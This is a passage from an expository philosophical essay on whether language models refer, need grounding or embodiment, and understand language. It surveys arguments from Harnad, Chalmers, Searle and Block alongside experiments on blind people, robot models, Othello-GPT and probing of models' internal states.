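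Lederman and Mahowald consider four other ways human intentions might give the name its reference. First, human ratings used in training could supply the connection, but they expect that models trained without ratings could do the task well enough too. Second, the developers might have intended the model's words to refer. Then the same network would produce meaningful text if one team built it as a chatbot, but not if another team built it to measure how probable sentences are. Third, the user might have intended the name to refer to whoever fits the description, but the output would seem just as meaningful if a random process had produced the prompt. Fourth, readers might give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald find this option the most promising for bibliotechnism, but it has trouble explaining why a sentence that the wind blows into the sand means nothing, since readers could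 interpret that too.

Lederman and Mahowald think a simpler explanation is that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. For them, the example is direct evidence that models have intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald think anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become slightly more confident that models do. They add that having intentions would not make models especially intelligent, since rabbits and spiders may have them too.

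The example is ambiguous. Several of the clues also fit Saint-Just and Couthon, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and were executed with him. Any reference the invented name has might also come from the words in the description, which have histories of their own. The case for an intention would be stronger if GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre before writing the clues, or kept to him under further questioning, but a single answer cannot show either. Lederman and Mahowald also propose a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture from typed characters, names its parts and then describes it using those names. They expect models to succeed but did not test them.

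### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière look inside the model for the connection between words and things. They take two conditions from theories of how brain states come to be about things.

The first condition for representing a thing is that a state must carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Smoke does not represent fire, however, because it cannot be wrong. Evolution, learning or training must therefore also have selected the state because it carried that information. For example, evolution favoured certain neurons in the visual system because they respond to edges. Their function is now to detect edges, so firing when no edge is present is an error.

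Language models could meet the first condition indirectly, because they learn from what people write, and the world affects what people write. Most people also know of enriched uranium only from others, yet their statements about it still refer to uranium.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to human ratings. Developers often instruct raters to prefer truthful answers, and whether an answer is truthful depends on the facts. If training keeps an internal state because it helps the model give true answers about uranium, that state has acquired the function of tracking uranium. A false answer then counts as a failure of that function, not just an unlikely string. In the published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they conclude that language models can meet both conditions without images or a body.

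On this account, training on images is not enough for referential grounding either. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gave it no function that depends on how the world is, so a text-only chatbot may have referential grounding even though CLIP lacks it.

However, raters can only reward what they believe to be true. When they share a mistake, training favours the mistaken answer, and the resulting states may have the function of pleasing raters rather than tracking facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a representation can often be wrong and still have its function, as when an animal flees from a predator that is not there. But this does not show which of the two functions the states have. Automatic checks avoid this problem where they apply, since whether a program passes its tests does not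 depend on anyone's opinion.

There is more reason to doubt text prediction alone, because it rewards a model for matching its documents even when they are false. If most websites credited Peano with Gödel's proof, a model would predict text better by following the websites than by following the facts. The most likely exceptions are domains in which the text closely follows what it describes. In a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of a model trained only on the moves of a board game. Keeping track of the position helps it predict the next move, so training may select internal states because they track the board. They make this claim tentatively, and it does not extend easily to ordinary prose about elections or rainstorms. They also suggest that whatever a model's states represent may not match human concepts.

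### Harnad's reply and borrowed grounding

According to the argument about uranium, models are in the same position as people, because both learn about uranium from others. Harnad disagrees. People can learn a word from a definition because they have already grounded the words it uses, or can trace them back to words they learned by dealing with things. A language model has no such starting words, so Harnad says it cannot learn from definitions in this sense, however many it reads. It can still teach a person, as a dictionary can, because only the learner needs the grounding.

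Harnad therefore distinguishes two versions of Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person. The original version requires only conversation, while the robotic version also requires the machine to deal with objects as a person does. He holds that only a machine able to pass the robotic version could ground its words. He says that language models pass the verbal test by cheating, with an enormous set of crib notes written by people whose words were grounded.

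Mandelkern and Linzen challenge this view with the case of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use the screen and writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano. Harnad would apparently have to say that Izzy's words are ungrounded. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and this may be why we readily accept that he means what he writes. Nobody has shown that a language model wants anything, so the case is better evidence that meaning doesn't require senses than that language models mean what they write.

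Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it, because they use content that people have already grounded. They compare two routes to an answer. A person consults reliable texts and interprets them, while a user of a model writes a prompt and interprets the output. For a person in situation h, with certain knowledge and a certain question, the model's answer is sound if

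P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here, a hallucination is any statement that the user takes from the output but that an ideally placed person could not draw from the reliable texts. If those texts support only 1564 as the year of Shakespeare's birth, the answer 1565 is a hallucination. This differs from the usual definition of a hallucination as a false statement, because a lucky guess counts even though it is true, and an error that the model shares with the reliable texts does not count.

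The framework also includes an arrow for experience, which runs from people to the world, but no matching arrow for models. Floridi and colleagues thus build the difference between people and models into their diagram, which makes their claim precise but does not independently support it. In their comparison, the person also answers from texts. An externalist could accept that models rely on grounded human content and reply that most people do too when they talk about Peano. Harnad agrees with Floridi and colleagues that models lack grounding, but calls the experience arrow a "pale abstraction" of the ability to do things with objects.

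Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, questions the idea that reference hooks one word to one thing. Nobody can observe such a hook in another person. We judge that others are referring to Paris from what they do with the word, such as telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepting corrections and staying on the subject. Rhee calls the pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses around an expression its referential profile. People's dealings with the world shape their language, and training turns regularities in that language into numerical relations inside a model. On this view, models may have a derivative form of reference, without the perception, memory or responsibility of human reference.

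This helps to explain how a model can select the right Paris in context, which a chain of past uses does not settle. Rhee cites internal features of models that correspond to particular entities, but treats them as indirect evidence. However, if we attribute reference to other people because of their public use of words, it seems we should also attribute it to a model that used words equally well. Rhee therefore needs a further reason for calling the model's reference derivative.

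### What each position requires

Harnad is right if a word can be grounded only for a system that learned enough categories by acting on things and being corrected. This requirement would exclude Izzy as well as language models. Floridi and colleagues need a weaker claim, that direct experience makes a difference in kind even for subjects that people know only from texts.

The externalists are right if models belong to our speech community, or if words can keep their reference when produced by something outside it, as words on a photocopy do. The photocopy example makes the second option easy to accept for existing names but not for invented ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires that training selected some internal states because they carry information about things, and not merely about text or raters' opinions. Researchers can investigate this by comparing how a model's states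 respond when the usual wording doesn't match the facts.

Even if the defenders are right about reference, the critics may still be right that language models don't understand. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that grounding is not sufficient for understanding, since neurons can represent edges without knowing anything about them. But if models do have grounding, critics can no longer argue that they lack understanding because their words have no connection to things.

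## Embodiment: does understanding need senses and a body?

Many critics think that because models have no body, they would not understand language even if their words referred to things. These critics can mean any of three separate claims, each with its own argument: that understanding needs senses, that it needs action, or that it needs a living body with something at stake.

The argument that understanding needs senses is the oldest. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the philosopher John Locke tells a story, retold in *Aligning sensations*, about a studious blind man who boasted that he finally understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke concluded that nobody can get a simple idea such as a colour from words alone. Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary has the same problem with every word.

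The argument for action is that watching teaches less than doing. A learner may notice that streets are wet when people carry umbrellas, and can find out by opening an umbrella that this doesn't make the street wet. The biologist Francisco Varela and his co-authors went further, as *On the Bodily Basis of Human Cognition* explains, and held that sensory and motor activity constitutes the perceived world itself. Supporters also cite brain research. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) mentions a finding that reading "kick", "pick" or "lick" activates the motor cortex region for the leg, hand or face. However, much of this evidence is correlational, as *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out, so the activity may be a by-product of understanding the word.

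The argument that understanding requires a living body starts with an organism's needs. Sugar is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium has to keep itself alive. Philosophers in Varela's tradition infer that things have significance only for a system that can fail to survive. Mitchell's remark that people care about the consequences of what they do suggests a similar conclusion.

A model that receives video has a kind of sensory input, and a robot that learns from its own mistakes also acts and gets feedback, but neither has anything at stake.

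### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun's case for the senses is about quantity. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an older version of his comparison between the text that a large language model reads and what a four-year-old has seen in 16,000 waking hours:

Text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

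The child has taken in 50 times as much data as the text contains, even though a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through the text. LeCun concluded that text contains too little data for a system to learn how the world works from it.

His newer figures no longer put the child ahead. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and that the child has taken in about the same amount. Spread over 16,000 hours, this is about 1.7 million bytes per second, or a little under one byte per second for each fibre, where the older version assumed ten. The lower rate is more realistic. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas, of about 10 million bits per second for a human eye, or 2.5 million bytes per second for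 two.

Even a large lead in bytes would not show that the child had learned more, because the number of bytes received does not measure how much is learned. At LeCun's newer rate, a child who looks at a bedroom wall for an hour receives about 6 billion bytes, nearly all of them repetition. The sentence "The wall holds up the roof" takes 26 bytes and may teach her more. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a system that learns by predicting one part of its input from another needs the parts to be related. That is true, but it means the comparison depends on how much structure a learner can extract, which neither byte total measures.

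Text has an advantage here because people have already selected what they thought was worth saying. Xie and Alanwar describe language as a form of compression, in which the word "car" takes a few bytes and replaces a photograph that takes a few hundred thousand. But they add that the compression works only because the listener already knows what a car is. Critics can fairly ask where a model would get that knowledge, though this question is about the content of text rather than its size in bytes.

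Blind children are a better test of the byte argument. Touch carries about a million bits per second, and hearing and smell about 100,000 each, according to estimates from the 1980s. In 16,000 hours, that adds up to roughly 9 × 10¹² bytes, less than half the text in LeCun's older comparison. Children blind from birth still learn to talk and reason, so the amount of data they receive cannot explain why they are ahead of a model.

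Comparing words alone gives the critics more support. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, whereas GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, GPT-3 received more than 6,000 times as much language. Children must be drawing on something besides words, but the comparison does not show whether it is their senses, their actions, other people or the brain they were born with.

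### Chalmers's thinker without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) examines the thesis that something can think only if it can sense or once could. He counts almost anything as sensing, including awareness of one's own body, and says his arguments work equally well if the thesis also requires movement.

An eleventh-century thought experiment by the philosopher Avicenna comes close to a counterexample. A man comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be aware that he existed. But the floating man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses or even mental images. It might be an AI system that starts by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that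 there are infinitely many prime numbers.

1. A pure thinker is conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible, unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise.
3. There is no good reason of this kind for pure thinkers.
4. So thought without senses is possible, and a lack of senses does not by itself prevent a system from thinking.

Chalmers spends most of his argument on the third step. One objection to it is that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. He accepts this for "red" but finds it much less plausible for "two". He responds similarly to the views that all thought depends on the thinker's surroundings, tools, body or movement, arguing that the evidence for each view supports it for some thoughts but not for all.

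A pure thinker could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", and perhaps not "walking" or "dancing". It could understand space as mathematics but not as something one sees. It could not think about Barack Obama, since nothing would connect it to him. Chalmers then lets the thinker read and write, which makes it more like a language model. It could then think about Obama through other people's use of his name, but its understanding of "red" would remain partial.

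Readers who find a pure thinker easy to imagine may be attributing to it their own grasp of numbers, which they acquired partly by counting things they could see and touch. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have argued that even abstract human concepts have a sensory basis. Chalmers answers that few researchers accept this view, and that Barsalou himself allows that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory basis.

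Another objection is that a mind might be possible but have no way to develop. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born without senses would never learn to think. Training on text may avoid this problem, because people with senses wrote the text, but this would have to be shown for actual models, and Chalmers does not claim to have shown it. He also sets aside arguments that thought requires biology, so his paper does not answer the claim that understanding requires a living body.

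Chalmers's argument succeeds against the claim that a system without senses cannot think about anything. It gives much weaker support to the claim that models understand cups, stairs and car parks, because he expects a thinker without senses to have an incomplete grasp of such things.

### What people blind from birth know

Experiments can partly answer how incomplete it would be. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers measured how far the two groups agreed about which animals belonged together, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

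Agreement was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile and pigs and flamingos in a pink one, but blind participants made no such groups.

Blind participants did worst on colour, as Locke would have expected, even though sighted participants found colour the easiest to put into words. This is evidence against the idea that blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues think they instead infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, an explanation Locke would not have expected. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have wings and feathers, but not what colour they are.

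Blind people understand more about colour than this test suggests. Aheimer, Montané Manrara and Bedny compared 20 blind and 20 sighted adults and found that the blind adults were less likely to know the colours of particular objects. But according to the National Eye Institute (2021), the full study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), found that blind participants understood as well as sighted ones that two bananas are probably the same colour, and why. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who went blind early in life also tend to judge red heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

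Someone who knows a fact may still not use it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants correctly named the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

These studies refute the idea that people need sight to understand visible things. They do not show that language is enough, because the participants could touch, hear, move around and ask questions. Chalmers notes that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, still had touch, smell and taste. A language model trained only on text has none of these, so its performance on similar tests is better evidence of what can be learned from language alone.

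### What models learn about the senses from text

Text contains the structure of some perceptual domains. Chalmers cites research by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and others in which models trained only on text arranged colours and spatial directions in nearly the same way as models also trained on images.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of concepts. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 English words on several scales and compared the answers with existing ratings from more than 4,000 people. Seven scales covered qualities not directly about the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a given sense, including the sense of one's own inner body, and five measured how much they experience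 it by moving a part of the body, such as the legs or the mouth.

People do not fully agree on such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with people to the agreement between one person and another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Model | Pretrained on | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
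|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worse on scales more closely tied to the body. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement were poor either because people may seldom describe their movements in writing or because concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. They note that damage to the motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words, which is stronger evidence for the second explanation than brain activity alone.

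Images seem to have helped GPT-4. It improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely linked to vision in human ratings, such as how easily people can picture a thing. How closely a scale was linked to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across the 18 scales, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM. But the newer models may have differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies did not release enough detail to separate the effects. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which weakens the case that images made the difference.

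The ratings for the GPT models date from 2023. The test is also limited because it measures what a model knows about human experience, and a blind person could answer many of its questions about sight correctly. Xu and colleagues first asked the models how much they experienced a thing by smelling it, but the models answered that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience it that way. Models may also have some of this knowledge without showing it in their answers. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes later work in which further training on a sample of human ratings substantially improved models' answers for other words. The sample may have taught the models how to use what they had learned from text, or it may have given them information that only people with bodies could supply.

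### Models that see and move

Image training brought GPT-4 only a small gain on text-only tasks. Chalmers points out that versions with and without it got similar scores on law school exams and other standardised tests. If missing senses were the main obstacle to understanding, the gain should have been large. Even when a task includes pictures, models do not always use them.

Xie and Alanwar measured this with an experiment from the psychology of perception. They showed six models a marker on a ruler and also gave them a sentence that stated its position, with a slight conflict between the two. Across trials they blurred the picture or made the sentence vaguer. When people's senses disagree, they rely more on whichever is more precise. In the simplest case, the ideal weight for the picture is

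w = (1/σₚ²) / (1/σₚ² + 1/σₛ²)

where σₚ and σₛ are the typical errors of the picture and the sentence. If the picture's error is half the sentence's, the picture should get 80 per cent of the weight. All six models adjusted in the right direction, but by only 11 to 82 per cent of the ideal amount. Between 39 and 78 per cent of their answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence.

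Pictures affect these models' answers. When shown photographs of bananas recoloured purple, the models usually gave the colour in the photograph. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" made them slightly more likely to get the colour wrong.

Robots add movement. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces commands for a robot arm. Xie and Alanwar tested two of these models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, in a simulator. They kept each scene the same but replaced the instruction with one for another task that the arm could do in that scene.

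In one set of tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so only the instruction specified which one to pursue. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 both completed the new task about 97 per cent of the time. In another set, each arrangement of objects had always gone with the same task during training. When told to do a new task, OpenVLA-OFT did it in at most 1 per cent of attempts and did the task from training in at least 97 per cent. It did the old task almost as reliably when the instruction was gibberish. π0.5 did the new task in 28 per cent of attempts, the old one in 30 per cent and neither in 42 per cent.

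OpenVLA-OFT picked up the right object every time, but the words it was given made no difference. A robot's success therefore doesn't prove that it connects words to things, although the results with ten goals show that the same kind of model can learn to use words when nothing else identifies the task.

Other failures concern vision and movement. Xie and Alanwar review a study in which modest changes to the camera angle or starting position cut the success rate from 95 per cent to below 30. In another study, models that had succeeded 90 per cent of the time failed every time after researchers moved the objects or changed the task.

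Critics can take this as evidence that adding a camera and an arm to a language model does not produce understanding. Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025), in *Will Multimodal Large Language Models Ever Achieve Deep Understanding of the World?*, blame the order of learning. Children build complicated concepts on simpler ones, whereas models usually get their training data in random order. Their explanation is plausible, but the robot experiments do not test it. The experiments also do not test Harnad's view that a learner must be corrected by the results of its own actions, because the robot models learned by copying recorded demonstrations.

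### Learning from video instead of words

LeCun, by contrast, thinks developers should start with video and action and not build on a language model at all. His company, AMI Labs, is developing world models along these lines, with about a billion dollars in funding.

Video is harder to predict than text in one respect. If a ball could roll either way, a language model can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, but a system that must draw the next frame does best, on average, by drawing a blur with a faint ball on both sides. LeCun's method, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), avoids drawing the frame. One network turns the video into a more abstract description, and another predicts the description of the part that is missing or still to come. As The Next Web explains, this lets the system ignore details it could never guess, such as the movement of individual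 leaves.

The most relevant published result comes from V-JEPA 2, a model trained in 2025 by researchers at Meta, LeCun's former employer. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of video from robots. Given a picture of the goal, the model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had no data from. This supports LeCun's view that a system can learn something useful about physical things from video, with very little experience of action. It does not rule out that a system trained on text could learn the same things, and picking up objects is very different from most of what people mean by understanding.

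World Labs, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, works on what she calls spatial intelligence. Its model Marble turns text, pictures or video into three-dimensional scenes that users can move around in. To keep a room consistent from every side, a model must have learned a lot about how spaces look. But a model can generate a scene that looks right without being able to predict what would happen if someone pulled out the bottom book of a pile.

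Research on people partly supports LeCun. Xie and Alanwar cite studies of patients with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language but can still do arithmetic and reason about what others are thinking. Human thought evidently does not depend on language alone. But adults with aphasia learned to think before they lost their language, and a machine might acquire the same abilities in another way. If world models succeed, they will show that video and action are a good way to learn about the world. To show that senses are necessary, researchers would also have to find something that no amount of text could teach.

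Adding video or robot arms to a model does not address the claim that understanding needs a living body, because neither gives the system anything to lose. The best reason to accept the claim is that a living thing has its own standard of error. A bacterium that swims away from sugar starves, whereas a model's answer is wrong only by the standards of its developers and users. But this may explain why a creature cares about being right better than it explains what understanding is. A clerk can understand a tax rule that makes no difference to her life. A defender of the claim could answer that she could learn the rule only because other things matter to her. No test of a model's answers can settle this, because if the claim is true, even a model that never made a mistake would lack understanding. For the same reason, the lack of a living body does not predict any particular errors.

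## Understanding: definitions, thought experiments and what is found inside models

People who disagree about whether language models understand may not mean the same thing by the word. Three notions are in use.

1. **Understanding as behaviour.** A system understands a subject if it reliably responds well to it, including in situations that are new to the system.
2. **Understanding as internal organisation.** A system understands a subject if its responses come from the right kind of internal structure, such as states that represent things and links between those states that match how the things are related.
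3. **Understanding as conscious grasp.** A system understands only if it is aware of what the words mean, as a reader is when a confusing sentence suddenly makes sense.

In people, the three usually go together, but not always. A student can feel sure she has grasped a proof and then be unable to use it. Another can pass an exam by memorising last year's answers without seeing how they are connected.

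*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) shows that both sides of the dispute switch between these notions. Researchers who think models understand mostly cite test results, which are evidence about behaviour. Google's PaLM, for example, often equalled or beat people on standard tests of language understanding. Their opponents reply that models have no mental models of the world, which is a claim about internal organisation. Some add that a model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle, which is a claim about conscious experience.

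Mitchell and Krakauer also cite a 2022 poll of researchers who work on language processing. Of the 480 who replied, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49 per cent disagreed. Since the question did not specify a sense, two researchers could have given opposite answers while agreeing about everything a model can do.

Good test results can also mislead. In one test that Mitchell and Krakauer describe, a model read an argument that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. It then had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an early Google model, did almost as well as people on such items. But researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the correct statement. When they changed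 the items to remove this clue, BERT did no better than guessing. The changed test still measured behaviour, so this result is no objection to the first notion as long as that notion requires success under varied conditions.

Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding depends on concepts, meaning internal models of things, situations and causes. But they do not define understanding, as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out. They ask whether a system that had only statistical correlations would have a new, nonhuman form of understanding if it could do everything these concepts let people do. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, propose that language models build their own form of understanding from text. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) attributes much of the dispute to the assumption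 that understanding is one uniform thing. Separating different notions of understanding does not end the dispute, however, because people can still ask whether language models satisfy each one.

### The Chinese room

John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980, in response to researchers who claimed that their programs literally understood simple stories. He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but when people outside pass in questions, he follows the rules for handling the shapes and passes back answers so good that they believe a Chinese speaker wrote them. The octopus that overhears messages has to find the patterns itself and eventually fails, but Searle has complete instructions and never gives a bad answer.

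The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in roughly these steps.

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding, there is a program that would make anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough for understanding.

Critics who make the best-known objection, the systems reply, accept that Searle would not understand Chinese. They argue that he is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. He would then be the whole system, and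 he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he also thought it ridiculous that combining a person who doesn't understand with "bits of paper" could produce understanding.

Searle's answer assumes that if anything in his head understood Chinese, he would know. The philosopher David Cole disputes this. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, how tall the speaker is and what he had for breakfast. The answers depend on the program and do not describe Searle. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a mind other than Searle's. Cole's argument shows that Searle's ignorance of Chinese cannot rule out such a mind, though it does not prove that one exists.

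Searle's image of a man with a rulebook understates the work involved. To produce one token with GPT-3 by hand, he would have to do about one multiplication and one addition for each of its 175 billion weights, which would take about 11,000 years at one operation per second. The size of the calculation does not refute his argument, but it is a reason to distrust quick intuitions about what the process could produce, such as many people's doubt that the room could contain a second mind.

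Defenders of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room could not understand Chinese. They propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras, wheels and arms, so that it could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Searle answered that if he took the computer's place, the camera's signals would reach him as digits on a tape. He would have more symbols to process and no idea that some came from a hamburger. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle's answer shows only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong sort of link between a computer and the world. Another sort of link might work. Harnad, who has defended Searle against the systems reply, holds that even a robot with grounded words would lack the feeling of understanding.

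Searle, too, later stated his conclusion in terms of consciousness. His argument is most persuasive about the third notion, because he can tell from his own experience that he does not grasp what the symbols mean. It gives no reason to deny the first, because he stipulates that the answers are perfect. But it is unclear how much conscious experience matters to understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and correctly answers 12, but consciously experiences being asked for the sum of 10 and 14. If she always answered such questions correctly, it would be odd to deny that she understood them. We also credit toddlers and dogs with some understanding of language without first determining what they experience.

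Under the second notion, whether the room understands depends on what is in the rulebook, which the basic story does not specify. The rulebook could be a list of ready-made answers or a simulation of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle considered the simulation and thought it obvious that it would not understand either, but it would be organised completely differently from a list. His own experience in the room would be much the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to judge whether the difference matters.

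### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length, all written in advance by programmers. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test in conversations up to that length, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence, because the programmers had already done all the thinking.

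If Block is right, two systems can behave identically although only one of them understands. To judge whether a system understands, we would have to know how it produces its answers as well as how good they are. Someone who accepts only the first notion could insist that the table understands, but few people are willing to say so.

Nobody could build the table, because it would have to hold too many conversations. If only ten tokens made sense at each point in a conversation, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ different conversations of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model with 175 billion weights can store almost none of these conversations, so it must construct most of its replies from patterns that it also uses in other conversations.

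These patterns could still be shallow. But in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) think that research on what happens inside models has made it increasingly hard to defend the sceptical view that models rely on statistics about word sequences and on shortcuts like BERT's.

### A board inside a model

Their clearest example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues presented in 2023. In the board game Othello, each disc a player places must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves does not directly show whose disc is on a square.

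Li's team trained the model to predict the next move from lists such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They also withheld from training every game that began with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games. The model predicted legal moves in those games too, so it cannot simply have memorised its training data.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small separate program that learns to detect a fact from a model's internal state, which is a list of numbers x. The researchers collect many such states and label each with the true answer, for example whether a given square holds a black disc. The simplest probe then learns a set of weights w and a constant b, and calculates

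w · x + b

A positive result means that the square holds a black disc, a negative one that it does not.

These simple probes made many errors on Othello-GPT. More complicated probes, which were themselves small neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. However, a powerful probe may compute the board from other information in the model's state, even if the model has not computed it. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of this doubt by training simple probes to detect whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of whether it was black or white. These probes were almost always right.

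Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might not use it. Both teams therefore changed the model's internal state to represent a different board, for example one with a white disc in place of a black one, and let the model continue. It then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one.

This is strong evidence that predicting tokens can give a network a world model that it uses. Bhatia asked whether a model has learned the 15 puzzle or only the sentences. In Othello, at least, the model has learned more than the sentences. But Othello has only 64 squares, and every move is visible in the text. Nanda's team also found that the model relied less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game. They suggested that simpler rules were good enough by then.

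### Taxi routes and orbits

Detecting individual facts in a model does not show that they fit together. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, using models trained on turn-by-turn directions between Manhattan intersections, based on real taxi journeys. Given a start and a destination, a model nearly always produced a route that a car could follow, and probes could usually detect which intersection the route had reached.

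The streets open to a driver depend on where the car is, not on how it got there. If two routes lead to the same intersection, a model with a coherent map should therefore allow the same continuations after both, but the models often did not. When the researchers drew the map that a model's routes implied, it contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers that do not exist. The errors also made the model worse at handling detours. When the researchers forced a different turn about one time in a hundred, the share of valid routes fell from nearly all to about two thirds.

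A model trained on random drives through the city recovered the map much better than one trained on the shortest routes, possibly because random drives include streets and turns that efficient ones avoid. Training a model to predict tokens therefore does not inevitably produce an incoherent map, but a model can have one even when its predictions are nearly perfect.

In 2025, Vafa and another group of colleagues asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. Newton explained such orbits with the law

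F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further to predict forces, which should be easy for a system that has organised what it knows around this law. It did badly. They then searched for a formula that would fit its predictions. They found complicated expressions that made no physical sense, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

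A system can predict orbits without knowing about forces, so the result is less damaging than it may sound. Kepler described the planets' elliptical orbits decades before Newton explained them with gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer use the step from Kepler to Newton as an example of human understanding developing towards short, causal explanations. The model succeeded in the way Kepler did, and its original training required nothing more. But people who expect accurate prediction to lead to such explanations by itself have to say why it did not here.

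### Tracing an answer through Claude

Both of these models were small and specialised. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. They replaced parts of the network with components called features, which are easier to interpret, and traced how the features influenced one another.

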